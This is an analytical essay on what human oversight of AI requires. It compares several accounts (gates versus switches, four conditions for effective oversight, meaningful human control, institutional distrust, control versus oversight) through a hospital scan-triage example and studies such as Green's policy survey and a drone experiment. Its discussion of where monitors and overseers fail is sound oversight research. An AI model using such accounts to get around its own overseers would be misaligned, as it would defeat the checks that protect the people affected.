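The answer is to split the process into three. The radiologist is a gate for the cases the tool refers to her and has no role in the others. The third process, the tool's sorting of cases into clear and unclear, may matter most for safety. If the tool handles 1,000 scans and is confidently wrong about 2% of the 950 it keeps, 19 faulty reports go out that she never sees, however carefully she reads the other 50. Someone who regularly checked a sample of the 950 and could make the tool refer more cases would be a switch for the sorting, a role the radiologist does not fill by reading the unclear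 cases.

Splitting processes gives some power to whoever draws the boundaries, since a hospital could choose the ones that gave the answer it wanted. If the process is only the writing of drafts, the tool runs without the radiologist and she can override its drafts, so she looks like a switch. If the process runs from the patient's arrival to treatment, she is a gate, but so is the porter who wheels the patient to the scanner.

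The best protection against this is to define the process by its effects before asking about the people. A draft report affects a patient only once it is signed, so the relevant process includes the signature, and the radiologist who decides whether to sign is part of that process. Baum and Laux define an overseer with respect to a particular process, so the claim that a tool "has human oversight" is incomplete until somebody names the process.

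Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, are more sceptical and question whether the loop metaphor helps anyone understand what a decision requires of people or what they achieve. They argue that using the metaphor indiscriminately obscures both and lets writers present systems in the best possible light, much as "greenwashing" does for environmental records. Baum and Laux's definitions partly answer this complaint because they replace the metaphor with a question about cause and effect. But a company that advertises "a human on the loop" without naming the process gives its customers no more information than one that advertises "a human in the loop".

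### Whether an overseer has to stand outside

Baum and Laux also claim that human oversight implies an on-the-loop role. They present this as a lemma, a result that follows from earlier steps in the argument. An overseer can intervene but is not a necessary link in the default chain, and so need not be involved in every decision.

This does not follow from the third definition alone. In a better-staffed hospital, the radiologist might sign thirty reports a day. She has studied the tool's typical mistakes, can see how often her colleagues correct its drafts for each group of patients, and has a button that stops the tool. The hospital has told her to use all of this to protect patients. She is prepared, attentive, able to monitor and intervene, and has the right purpose, so she meets the definition of an overseer. She is also a gate, because no report goes out without her signature.

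The argument needs another premise:

1. An overseer monitors a process and can intervene in it.
2. A person monitors a process and intervenes in it only from outside its default chain.
3. Therefore a person who oversees a process is, in that role, outside its default chain.

Baum and Laux state the second step and treat it as true by definition. The argument is valid with this step, but anyone who thinks a required approval can be a form of oversight will reject the step.

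The premise has some merit. People ordinarily intervene in things that are already under way. A radiologist who refuses to sign doesn't interrupt the process, because it requires her answer and allows her to refuse. Likewise, a judge does not intervene in a trial by giving the verdict. The premise also has a practical argument in its favor, since a person who helps produce an output may find it hard to judge it impartially.

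Many people who write about oversight use the word differently, though. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes having a human in the loop as a common approach to oversight, in which the user must both prevent unintended harm and authorise consequential actions. The rule on biometric identification is consistent with this usage. Neither usage is a factual mistake. The premise is a proposal about how to use the word "oversight", and it should be judged by whether it helps.

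A hospital that accepts this view can't offer two hundred signatures a day as evidence of oversight. It must point to something else the radiologist does, such as tracking the mistakes she finds and stopping the tool when they multiply. The drawback is a rather awkward description of the radiologist in the better-staffed hospital. Baum and Laux allow one person to hold both roles, so they could say that she is a gate when she signs and an overseer when she studies the error rates. But if she spots a missed bleed in a draft, corrects it and realises that the tool has a fault, it is hard to say when she changed roles, and she protects the patient either way. The view is more useful as a reason to look for work beyond the signature than as a reason to discount what a careful signatory does.

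### Who oversees the hospital's tool

The shift supervisor is the strongest candidate for overseer of the queue. She is outside the default chain, watches the queue live and can change it within seconds. Whether she is an overseer depends on facts the hospital would have to check. If she can't read a scan, she needs some other way of recognising a dangerous change, such as the patient's symptoms or the referring doctor's note. She does not oversee the reports. She could stop new drafts by switching off the tool, but she never sees a report and would not know when to do it.

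The radiologist's signature is a required step in releasing each report, so signing doesn't make her an overseer, even if she reads every word. She could also be an overseer if the hospital gave her time, information about patterns across cases and a way to stop the tool. At present she has two hundred reports to sign, no way to stop the tool and no control over the queue.

The safety officer is outside both processes and can suspend the tool. She sees none of the reports before they go out, but her weekly review can still protect later patients, and Baum and Laux accept delayed review as a way of being on the loop. If weekly review is soon enough to reduce the risk substantially, she is the hospital's only overseer of the reports.

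The engineer understands the tool and can change it, so she has more preparation and power than most of her colleagues. But she lacks the purpose of an overseer, because the hospital has set up her job as retraining the tool to keep it accurate and online, and nobody has asked her to look for danger to patients. The department head chose the threshold with that danger in mind but has not looked at the results since. Baum and Laux recognise an anticipatory form of the on-the-loop role, in which people set the limits within which a system may act. The department head would have a better claim to that role if he monitored how the threshold worked in practice and changed it when patients were at risk.

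## The view that oversight depends on what the person knows, can do and intends

Sterz and colleagues hold that a person's oversight is effective if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. A hospital shift supervisor with training, a clear screen and a working switch can still leave patients in danger if she doesn't care what happens to them. None of the four conditions depends on whether the person is inside or outside the process, so the same conditions apply to a radiologist who signs reports and a supervisor who watches the queue.

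### From risk to four conditions

Sterz and colleagues derive the conditions from what oversight is for. They take its main objective to be reducing risk, though they accept that others could build a similar account around accuracy, trust or accountability. A person can usually avert a harm reliably, they argue, only if four things are true:

1. Some action open to her would avert it (causal power).
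2. She can actually perform that action (self-control).
3. She knows that the harm is imminent and which action would avert it (epistemic access).
4. She wants to avert it (fitting intentions).

Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that doesn't work gives the person none, however prominent it is. A person can have causal power even when using it would be foolish or unpleasant. Someone who halts a whole production line for fun has this power, and so does a supervisor who can switch off the hospital's tool on a busy night but would have to explain herself in the morning.

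A person has epistemic access when she knows enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong, what she can do about it and what would happen if she did. She can be unsure or ignorant about the rest. Some of this knowledge is social rather than technical. For example, someone who checks a hiring tool for unfairness has to know what unfair treatment looks like in that line of work.

Self-control means that the person can decide on any course of action open to her and follow it through. Drugs, lack of sleep or a seizure can take it away, and so can a dull job such as watching a fleet of autonomous vehicles. Acting quickly doesn't rule out self-control. Sterz and colleagues count it as a decision when an overseer realises that a factory robot is milliseconds from injuring a worker and hits the stop button by reflex, though they concede that others may see only an instinctive reaction.

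A person has fitting intentions for the role if they intend to reduce risks while giving proper weight to other interests, such as those of the system's users. Sterz and colleagues imagine a racist who oversees a university's admissions software and deliberately overrides it when it ranks people of colour highly. He has plenty of power, understands the rankings and knows exactly what he is doing, all of which makes him more dangerous.

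The condition concerns what a person intends, which is not quite the same as why. A supervisor who doesn't care about patients but is afraid of losing her job may still reverse every dangerous change in the queue, and she presumably meets the condition, at least while she remains afraid.

Sterz and colleagues leave competence off the list because epistemic access, causal power and self-control mostly cover it already. A competent person knows what to do and is able to do it. They still think that an incompetent overseer is unlikely to be effective, if she can be effective at all.

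The argument shows that the conditions are necessary better than it shows that they are sufficient, because each step describes something without which a person could succeed only by luck. It is still plausible that they are sufficient, since someone who sees a danger, can stop it and wants to will normally do so. She may sometimes accept a small risk because stopping the tool would delay other patients, but weighing the risk against the delay is part of her job.

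Effectiveness also comes in degrees. Sterz and colleagues deliberately use vague words such as "sufficient" and "fitting" in their definitions, because overseeing a factory robot requires different amounts of knowledge and power than overseeing an admissions tool. Calling an overseer effective means that she is effective enough for her setting. Sterz and colleagues don't try to settle how much is enough in a particular setting, such as a hospital.

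### What helps and what hinders

Sterz and colleagues also list sixteen factors that help or hinder people in meeting the conditions. They offer these as examples and say that some of the links need a lot of empirical research.

| Condition | What helps | What hinders |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | options to intervene, an adaptable system, training, expertise in the field | time pressure |
| Epistemic access | an adaptable and understandable system, interpretable inputs and outputs, preselection of outputs to review, training, expertise, conscientiousness, motivation, good job design, independent thinking, accountability | exhaustion, automation bias, time pressure |
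| Self-control | training, conscientiousness, motivation, good job design, accountability | exhaustion, automation bias |
| Fitting intentions | training, conscientiousness, motivation, good job design, accountability | exhaustion, automation bias, role conflicts, accountability |

Every design feature in the list affects only causal power or epistemic access. The manufacturer can supply a switch and a readable screen, but whether the supervisor is awake and means well depends mostly on whom the hospital hires, how it trains them and what else it asks of them. Training is the only factor that affects all four conditions.

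Accountability can help or hinder oversight. An overseer who expects to explain her decisions may pay closer attention. But if her hospital requires a written report after every override, she may let a doubtful output stand because she can't yet justify her suspicion. A badly designed job can instead lead people to override correct outputs to feel needed.

The abilities in Article 14 of the AI Act fit this scheme fairly well. Overriding the output and stopping the system require causal power and self-control, while understanding the system and interpreting its output are forms of epistemic access. Little in the text corresponds directly to intentions, although Sterz and colleagues note that the Act's penalties give people a strong incentive to comply. They also notice that Article 14(4) mentions the system's output but never its input. If the emergency department stopped entering patients'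 symptoms and the hospital's tool started ranking scans without them, a supervisor who could interpret the ranking perfectly might still not know why it had become worse.

### An overseer with the wrong aims

Kevin Baum co-wrote this account and, two years later, published a definition of an overseer with Laux. The account and the definition overlap heavily. An overseer gains much of their epistemic access from preparation and the rest from being well placed to monitor. Conscious monitoring requires self-control, and intervening requires causal power.

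The four conditions do not cover the word "systematically" in Baum and Laux's definition. The neurologist who spots a mistake in passing and switches off the tool meets all four at that moment, but the definition excludes her.

The other mismatch concerns aims. Baum and Laux require the preparation and position to exist "in order to substantially reduce AI-induced risks". This phrase could describe why an organisation created the role or why the person in it acts. Suppose the university trained its racist overseer thoroughly, gave him the right information and created his post to prevent unfair rejections. He meets Baum and Laux's definition if the phrase describes the role, but not if it describes his own aims. He fails Sterz and colleagues' conditions either way.

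The first reading fits the rest of the definition better, because systematic preparation comes from an organisation. It is also more practical, since an inspector can check a training record but not an intention. However, it would let the university truthfully report that it had a human overseer while he was the main danger to its applicants.

### Responsibility and meaningful human control

Theories of moral responsibility commonly require a causal connection to an event, knowledge of the situation and some autonomy. Sterz and colleagues accordingly define a person as morally responsible for something if and only if she can establish a sufficient causal connection to it, knows enough about her situation, and can decide on a course of action and follow it through. These are the first three conditions again, which gives them a formula:

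Effective oversight = moral responsibility + fitting intentions

The racist overseer is fully responsible for his overrides, but his aims make him ineffective. A well-meaning supervisor whose stop button doesn't work is also ineffective, but she isn't responsible for the harm she couldn't prevent. Several people can be responsible for the same risk. Sterz and colleagues warn against treating their definition as a guide to legal liability.

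Most people would blame a supervisor who arrives drunk and misses a bleed, because she chose to drink before her shift. Read literally, though, the formula implies that she is not responsible, because by three in the morning she has lost her self-control. Philosophers use the term "tracing" for holding someone responsible for a later failure because of an earlier choice.

Tracing is half of the best-known philosophical account of human control over machines. Campaigners and diplomats had called for "meaningful human control" over weapons that select their own targets, but nobody had a detailed theory of what the phrase meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to provide one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They argue that being in the loop is not enough, since a person may be able to influence only the less important parts of a process, or may only press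 a button whenever a light goes on. The overseer who stops the factory robot by reflex is not just responding to a signal, because they have seen what is about to happen to the worker.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of "guidance control", which holds that people are responsible for an action if the mechanism that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. An agoraphobic who can't go into the street to help an injured person recognises the reason to help, but the phobia stops them from acting on it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an autonomous system as part of the mechanism through which people act, and they require two things of it.

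The first is tracking. The system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on them. In simplified form, if *R* is a reason for the system to do *A*:

- If *R* holds, the system does *A*.
- If *R* did not hold, the system would not do *A*.

Both must remain true across a wide range of circumstances. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that told wolves from huskies almost perfectly, but did so by detecting snow in the background. It would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. The hospital's tool might similarly have learned that scans from the emergency department's machine often show bleeds, and move all of them up the queue. Patients would benefit until the department got a second machine, whose scans the tool would not move up. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* contrasts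 this condition with classic control theory in engineering, which focuses on the causal connection between controller and machine.

The second condition is tracing. *Many roads lead to Rome*, an interview study of physicians, quotes the original requirement that the system's actions be traceable to "a proper moral understanding" on the part of someone who designs or uses it. An airline pilot, for example, should check before take-off that the collision-avoidance system will let him do what he ought to do. If he doesn't, he may be responsible for a crash that he could no longer prevent in the air. If he checked properly but the designers made a mistake, they may be responsible.

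Sterz and colleagues' conditions describe a person, whereas tracking and tracing describe a system together with the people who design and use it. The system may track the reasons of programmers or legislators, so it could be under meaningful human control while the person watching it is half asleep. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also accept that a system under such control may pursue bad goals, so their theory cannot replace the requirement that the person have fitting intentions.

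It also leaves open whose reasons count, and which ones. Baum and colleagues draw on later work by Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio that separates immediate reasons from more distant ones, such as plans and values. A self-driving car can respond correctly to every reason to brake, merge or yield and still ignore the driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* describes the concept as still relatively vague and contested in law.

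### Blame without control

Organisations can hold a person responsible without giving her what responsibility requires. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes how blame for an accident can fall on someone who had limited control over an automated system. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of the nearest human operator.

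Elish's first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators had to infer it from a tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the remaining pumps, and over a third of the core's uranium melted. Within two weeks the *Los Angeles Times* ran a front-page headline blaming the accident primarily on human error. Repairs to a pipe had set off the accident, and it later emerged that the plant's managers had known about trouble with that pipe for weeks and had kept the reactor running.

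These operators had considerable causal power, which is how they made the accident worse, but they lacked epistemic access. Giving a switch to someone who can't see what is happening can add to the danger, and it makes her look guilty afterwards.

The pilots of Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board, had a similar problem. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and one pilot raised the nose when he should have lowered it. The angle became so extreme that the computer treated the reading as invalid, and the stall warning stopped. Each time a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again. Many American reports focused on the crew's confusion and mentioned only further down that Airbus had already begun replacing the sensors on that model.

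Elish argues that the arrangement itself directs blame towards the operators in these cases, though she doesn't claim that they made no mistakes. US aviation rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, while the autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover fails, only the pilot can be at fault on paper. This is why Elish considers a moral crumple zone more than a scapegoat.

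Operators don't always get the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation-therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses in six known accidents. Its operators could not have known about the software error that caused them, and investigators had already assigned fault to the manufacturer by the time the accidents became public. Elish's cases are too few to establish how often moral crumple zones occur, but they show that naming a responsible person doesn't make her responsible in Sterz and colleagues' sense.

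### An experiment with a doomed drone

People in such a position may also feel responsible for things they couldn't have changed. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on how much responsibility overseers feel when an AI narrows their choices. *Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs and colleagues, 2024) is an earlier, fuller account of the same experiment.

The researchers recruited 280 people online and analysed data from 274. Each participant watched ten 40-second videos of a simulated delivery drone. Towards the end of each video, a sound signalled a problem, such as strong wind, a low battery or an obstacle. Ten seconds later six actions appeared, including flying higher and landing immediately, and the participant had seven seconds to choose. The researchers divided the participants into groups that could select six, four, two or one of the actions. A simulated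 AI greyed out any others.

In the first nine rounds, exactly one action would save the drone, and the AI always left it available. In the tenth, every action led to a crash. The researchers then asked participants how much they agreed with statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone."

Participants with only one available action felt less responsible than those in every other group. They also felt that they had contributed less to the crash and known less about it. The researchers found no significant difference in felt responsibility among the groups with two, four and six actions. All the groups judged the developer similarly responsible. The abstract reports the same for the AI, but the results section includes a difference between the one-action and six-action groups.

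The one-action group also made faster and more accurate decisions over the first nine rounds, as expected, since their only button was the correct one. But they felt less autonomous and found the task less meaningful, and both differences grew over the rounds. Among participants with a choice, those who felt more autonomous chose correctly more often, by about five percentage points for each point on a seven-point scale. This is a correlation, and people may have felt freer because they knew what to do.

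Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can remove bad options without weakening felt responsibility, as long as people keep a meaningful choice, but they warn that this could tempt designers to offer pseudo-choices. The design of the last round makes the warning matter more than the conclusion. No action could have saved the drone, so nobody had the causal power to prevent the crash, and by Sterz and colleagues' definition nobody was responsible for failing to prevent it. Participants with two or more buttons still felt more responsible than those with one, a reasonable mistake after nine rounds in which their choices had mattered.

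Felt responsibility is therefore poor evidence that an overseer has real power. The evidence is also limited because the participants were not experts, no real drone was at risk, and the AI never removed the right action in a round where one existed. If it had, the one-action group would presumably have crashed more drones and had even better grounds for refusing blame.

### Oversight or good oversight

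Sterz and colleagues concede that their paper is "less helpful in assessing whether something is human oversight" than in assessing whether oversight is effective. Their working definition describes oversight itself much more loosely, as supervision of a system by at least one person, typically with authority to influence its operation or effects. The definition excludes engineering decisions, which they treat as a separate task even if the same person makes them.

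The four conditions cannot define oversight on their own. The racist in the admissions office lacks one of them and still holds the role of overseer, which is why he can do so much damage. Many people also meet all four without overseeing anything. For example, a radiologist who reads a scan without software has the power, knowledge, self-control and intentions to protect her patient. Sterz and colleagues say that their conditions apply to many roles in the development and use of AI.

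The choice of definition affects how one describes failure. The tutors whom Faas and colleagues observed working with an AI learning assistant were hardly overseers by Baum and Laux's definition. By the looser one, they were overseers whose university had left them with little causal power. The second description seems more useful to anyone who wants to improve oversight, because it treats the role as real and identifies what it lacks. It also makes it easier for an organisation to claim that it has oversight.

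Article 14 requires that people can *effectively* oversee a system, which implies that oversight can also be ineffective. The four conditions therefore test the quality of the hospital's oversight. The hospital still needs to determine separately who holds the role.

### The five people, risk by risk

The conditions apply to a person and a particular risk, so each of the hospital's five people can meet them well for one risk and poorly for another.

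The radiologist is the best placed to stop a wrong report because she can read the scan, can refuse to sign the report and wants the patient to recover. At two hundred reports a day, however, time pressure limits what she can know about each case, and exhaustion threatens her self-control by the afternoon. Her signature doesn't count against her here, though pressure to get reports out might distort her intentions. She is much less effective against a fault that shows up only across many patients.

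The shift supervisor has ample causal power over the queue, but a long, uneventful shift will test her self-control. If she can't recognise a dangerous change, the hospital has put her at risk of becoming a moral crumple zone, blamed for the failure because she had the switch and didn't use it.

The radiologist might notice a pattern of missed bleeds, while only the supervisor can stop the tool. Neither is effective against that risk alone. Gaube and colleagues describe a remedy in which someone who detects a risk she can't reduce alerts people who can. A telephone number and a rule that the supervisor must act on such calls would give the radiologist some of the causal power she lacks.

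The safety officer's epistemic access is limited to the missed bleeds that the hospital learns about, and a patient who goes to another hospital may never appear in her review. The engineer has technical knowledge but may not know which errors are dangerous to patients. If she aims only at a higher accuracy score, she could accept a few more missed bleeds in return for many fewer false alarms.

The department head has good intentions and the power to change the threshold, but he can't know whether he should unless he looks at the results. He would learn much of what he needs to know from the safety officer's weekly review.

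## The view that oversight belongs to institutions

Suppose the hospital cuts the radiologist's load to thirty reports a day, retrains the shift supervisor and gives her a better screen. Both women would still be working with a tool that the hospital's managers chose, and with the staff and time that the managers allow. On the fourth view, these decisions matter more than the qualities of the person working with the tool.

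### What 41 policies ask of people

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) collected 41 documents on how people should be involved when governments use algorithms. Twenty-three were laws or bills and eight were official guidance. The other ten concerned two controversial kinds of risk score, one used in American criminal courts and the other in child-protection screening in Allegheny County. Green uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a particular prediction or decision. His example is a judge deciding whether to follow a risk score's recommendation to release a defendant before trial.

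He sorts the documents by what they ask for:

- Twenty restrict decisions made solely by automated means, as Article 22 of the GDPR does.
- Fourteen stress discretion, meaning that an official may depart from the algorithm. Canada, for instance, requires a human to make the final decision when a federal decision is likely to have a high impact.
- Seven, including the European guidelines on Article 22, require the human contribution to be "meaningful". None defines the word precisely, though they generally ask for authority, understanding and attention to all the relevant facts.

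Green argues that restrictions on solely automated decisions achieve little, because an official already makes the final decision in most high-stakes settings. Giving officials discretion to override an algorithm has more effect, but the effect is often harmful. Police in London who used live facial recognition judged three times as many of the computer's matches to be correct as actually were. Judges in several parts of the United States frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants, which raised detention rates. They also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

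He argues that the conditions for meaningful involvement don't fix the policies. Researchers have found that explanations can make people trust a wrong recommendation more, and that seeing how a model works may make them worse at catching its errors. Training reduces automation bias without removing it. Risk scores also lead people to give risk more weight relative to other considerations without noticing.

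Green traces the difficulty to what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called the ironies of automation. An organisation usually adopts a machine because it outperforms people at some task, and then asks the same people to check its work, even though judging whether a prediction is good can be harder than making one.

The evidence is less one-sided than his conclusion. Green himself cites an evaluation in which Allegheny County's staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. Sterz and colleagues describe the research as mixed and point to other cases in which operators caught a machine's mistakes. Much of Green's recent evidence also concerns people who see a score while deciding cases, so it applies more directly to the radiologist than to the safety officer. He accepts that better design may help. For example, people in some experiments do better when they must make a preliminary decision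 before seeing the algorithm's. His evidence shows that a government shouldn't assume its overseers will succeed, but it doesn't show that they can't.

### How a person can shield a bad system

Green's second objection is that officials who trust a human safeguard have less reason to ask whether they should use the algorithm at all. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered COMPAS, a score of how likely a defendant is to be arrested within two years. The court worried about errors, bias and the defendant's right to due process, but allowed sentencing judges to use the score as long as they exercised discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so one that never does is useless.

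Police in Detroit arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The police chief blamed sloppy investigators, and the companies behind the system also blamed its operators. The detective and his commanding officer were disciplined. But the chief had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and he and the vendors had put it into service in a largely Black city even though such technology was known to perform poorly on Black faces.

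This is close to Elish's moral crumple zone, but Green emphasizes how the arrangement benefits the people in charge. Austria's public employment service praises its algorithm as objective and precise, but when critics object, the service describes it as only a "second opinion" that a person reviews. The hospital's managers could likewise advertise the tool's accuracy to patients and point to the radiologist's signature whenever someone finds a mistake.

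Green also distrusts policies that treat frequent overrides as a good sign. If officials have to override an algorithm often, he says, the agency should improve it or stop using it. That is right for an algorithm that supposedly predicts better than the official, but less convincing for a tool that saves time. A radiologist might correct one draft report in ten and still finish sooner, and more accurately, than if she had written all ten herself.

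Some harms would remain even if overseers caught every error. Critics of police facial recognition object to the surveillance, which more accurate matching makes worse. Green thinks good overseers would make such a system harder to oppose. This argument depends on the use being unjust, so it has little force against a tool that looks for bleeding in the brain.

### Justifying the system first

Green would require an agency to justify an algorithm in two stages before using it for high-stakes decisions. In the first stage, the agency writes a report on whether the algorithm is appropriate and how people will work with it. He would rule out some uses immediately, including facial recognition by the police. For other uses, whether an algorithm is appropriate depends on how much individual discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. To count as trustworthy, an algorithm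 must be open to inspection by outsiders, and independent testing must have shown that it is accurate and fair at the task, with a higher standard for higher-stakes decisions.

| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | People decide, with help from the algorithm only where research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| More trustworthy algorithm | The algorithm decides, mainly or entirely | People decide, with help from the algorithm only where research shows a benefit |

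The hospital requires a person's approval for the reports but not for the queue, which fits slightly awkwardly with the table. Whether a scan shows a bleed is close to a pure prediction problem, the kind for which Green thinks algorithms are most suitable. Deciding which patient should wait longer needs more discretion, because it means weighing a possible bleed against other emergencies.

If people will work with the algorithm, the agency must also show through testing before deployment that they can do the oversight it proposes. In the second stage, it publishes the report and seeks approval from the public or an elected body. Green's model is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the City Council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

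Green asks for much stronger evidence about overseers than he offers about councils. A councillor may understand a risk score no better than the judge who uses it, and Green concedes that nobody has yet worked out how to involve the public properly. A private hospital also has no obvious equivalent of a city council. But even if councillors are poor judges of software, Green's proposal has the advantage that the agency that wants the algorithm has to produce the evidence, and the managers who approved it can't easily blame the staff later. At present, a critic has to prove that the overseers are failing, usually after someone has suffered harm.

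### Designing for overseers who may fail

Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, also treats effective oversight as a problem of institutional design. He is more cautious than Green about what people can do, because they rely too much on algorithms in some settings and too little in others. He expects overseers to fail when they lack competence or have bad incentives, such as boredom, haste or a wish to please whoever pays them.

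Laux divides overseers by their relation to the decision. First-degree overseers, such as doctors, judges and content moderators, have "counterfactual influence", which means they could have changed the initial output. Second-degree overseers correct outputs afterwards by auditing records or hearing appeals. At Meta, the moderators who decide whether a post stays up are first-degree overseers. The company's Oversight Board, which hears appeals, is a second-degree overseer. In 2022 it restored a cartoon about the Colombian police that Meta's partly automated system had removed.

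On this account the radiologist is an overseer simply because her judgement helps to determine the report. Three years later, Baum and Laux no longer counted that contribution as oversight. Laux had already distinguished influence that constitutes a decision from influence that corrects it, so the main change is in which of the two he calls oversight. His earlier distinction also differs slightly from the one between gates and switches. If the supervisor had thirty seconds to veto each change in the queue, she would be a switch, but Laux's earlier test, read literally, would make her a first-degree overseer because she could prevent the change from ever taking effect.

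His remedy for both kinds of failure comes from the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, who argued that people can trust democracies because democratic institutions are built on distrust. Elections, courts and limited terms of office all allow for the possibility that officials will be incompetent or dishonest. Laux reduces Sztompka's twelve principles to six for the oversight of AI:

- Justification: an institution gives reasons for using the system and evidence that its overseers are up to the job.
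- Periodical mandates: auditors rotate, so that they have less reason to please a developer in the hope of another contract.
- Collective decisions: several people decide together, in case one of them is biased or corrupt.
- Limited competence of institutions: no oversight body has unlimited power, and other bodies with similar expertise can check it.
- Justiciability and accountability: people affected by a decision can appeal or go to court.
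- Transparency: the public can find out how the oversight works, how well it performs and whether the overseers themselves rely on AI.

These principles can conflict. A hospital that replaces its auditor every two years loses someone who has just learned how the tool fails. Groups can amplify their members' errors as well as correct them. The AI Act requires two people to confirm a biometric identification, but Laux argues that two are almost always too few to gain accuracy by pooling their judgements, and he would add a third if accuracy is the aim.

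Laux expects his principles to improve incentives more than competence, which seems right. A rule that auditors must rotate makes them harder to capture but doesn't improve their statistical skills. He also warns about Green's demand for evidence. A hospital can count the deaths that its overseers prevent, but people disagree about what adequate protection of a fundamental right is, so a report full of figures could make the answer look more certain than it is.

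### Control and oversight as separate jobs

Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, think that much of the confusion comes from using one word for two jobs. They call the two together "supervision" and define them roughly as follows:

- **Control** takes place before or during deployment and is operational. It works through the technology or through the way people and machines work together, and its aim is to prevent failures.
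- **Oversight** is a matter of management, policy or governance, or takes place after the event, or both. It often aims to find failures, put them right or give people a reason to avoid them in future.

The distinction between oversight and control draws on research about company boards, including a definition of oversight as monitoring other people's activities "and not doing things directly". For example, a board that reviews a factory's safety record is overseeing the factory, while a foreman who stops the production line is controlling it.

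By this definition, the hospital supervisor is exercising control when she switches off the tool. Manheim and Homewood list shutdown procedures under human control, along with having a human in the loop. They call real-time monitoring "active oversight" and say that it can trigger control. The supervisor would then be overseeing while she watches the tool and controlling when she switches it off. Active oversight is a sensible category, but it doesn't fit their general definition well, because monitoring happens before the harm and need not involve management or policy.

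Manheim and Homewood accept that whether someone oversees a system or is a human in the loop depends on where the organisation draws the system's boundaries. Suppose an inspector rejects faulty goods at the end of an automated production line. She oversees the system from outside if it is defined as the line alone, but she is a human in the loop if it includes her. Manheim and Homewood leave the choice of boundary to management, but insist that the organisation state what the inspector is there to achieve and how.

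Control requires either limits that someone has defined in advance or a person who can judge immediately what to allow. Oversight requires enough understanding of the system to detect failures. If the overseer is supposed to prevent harm in real time, there is a further condition:

Time until harm > time to notice, understand and act

A fuel injector works too fast for any person to meet this condition, so engineers have to build the limits in. After a failure, an organisation must be able to reverse or at least reduce the damage. A bank can often reverse a fraudulent payment, but a hospital can't always undo the effects of a missed bleed. Finding out why the bleed was missed may still protect the next patient. The organisation must also want to find failures, which Manheim and Homewood don't take for granted.

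An organisation can break these conditions without changing the software. Their example is a self-driving car whose safety depends on a passenger who can take over in heavy rain. If the operator starts using the car to transport children, no passenger can take over, and only the people who changed how the car is used can fix the problem.

Manheim and Homewood want organisations to record the risk that each method addresses, the conditions it needs and the ways it can fail. They also suggest a simple measure, which multiplies coverage, detection and remediation. With invented figures, suppose the safety officer's review covers 60% of scans, she finds half of the missed bleeds among them, and the hospital acts in time on 80% of those she finds:

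0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.24

The review deals with 24% of all missed bleeds. Even if the officer found every missed bleed in the scans she covers, the figure would rise only to 48%. To exceed 48%, the hospital would have to extend the review or act faster on her reports.

Their maturity model, adapted from one by Microsoft, grades an organisation's supervision on five levels:

1. The team does not define its risks or measure whether its methods address them, and publishes nothing about them. Manheim and Homewood regard any controls at this level as "safety-washing".
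2. The team publicises some safeguards but has a patchy view of the risks and leaves important ones unaddressed.
3. The team maps risks and safeguards correctly and in public, but has no full process for monitoring all the important risks.
4. The team documents risks, trade-offs and safeguards together, but only for some stages of the system's life, or without continuous monitoring and planned reviews.
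5. The team covers all appropriate risks, including those found in similar systems, publishes its safeguards before even internal use, and watches for new risks and uses.

The model would help a buyer compare two suppliers, but it grades how an organisation finds, documents and reviews its risks, not how much harm it prevents. Manheim and Homewood also warn that for some systems no form of supervision may be enough, and that good supervision can't settle whether anyone should build or use a particular system.

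### The individualist reply

Institutions act through people. When a city council approves an algorithm, its councillors have to understand the report, pay attention to it, be able to refuse and want to protect the public. Sterz and colleagues set the same four conditions for a person overseeing a machine. A committee can rubber-stamp a procurement report just as a radiologist can rubber-stamp a draft, so inattention may persist when oversight moves up the hierarchy.

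None of the institutional writers quite thinks that a committee can replace competent people, though this is a good reply to anyone who does. Manheim and Homewood's requirements for human control include attention, training and suitable incentives, and Laux's worries about competence and incentives closely resemble conditions about knowledge and intentions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* calls oversight "an organisational design problem before it is an interface one", but its principles concern the individual overseer. She must know that she may override the system, have practised on cases where it was wrong, and be able to slow the work down without damaging her career.

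The reply also depends on the institution. The radiologist may miss errors because she has too many reports. She knows about this risk and wants to reduce it, but only her managers can hire a colleague. If the four conditions apply to that risk, a manager needs to meet them. Some safeguards also aren't qualities of any individual. For example, training can't make an auditor independent if her promotion depends on the department she audits.

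### Words and appointments

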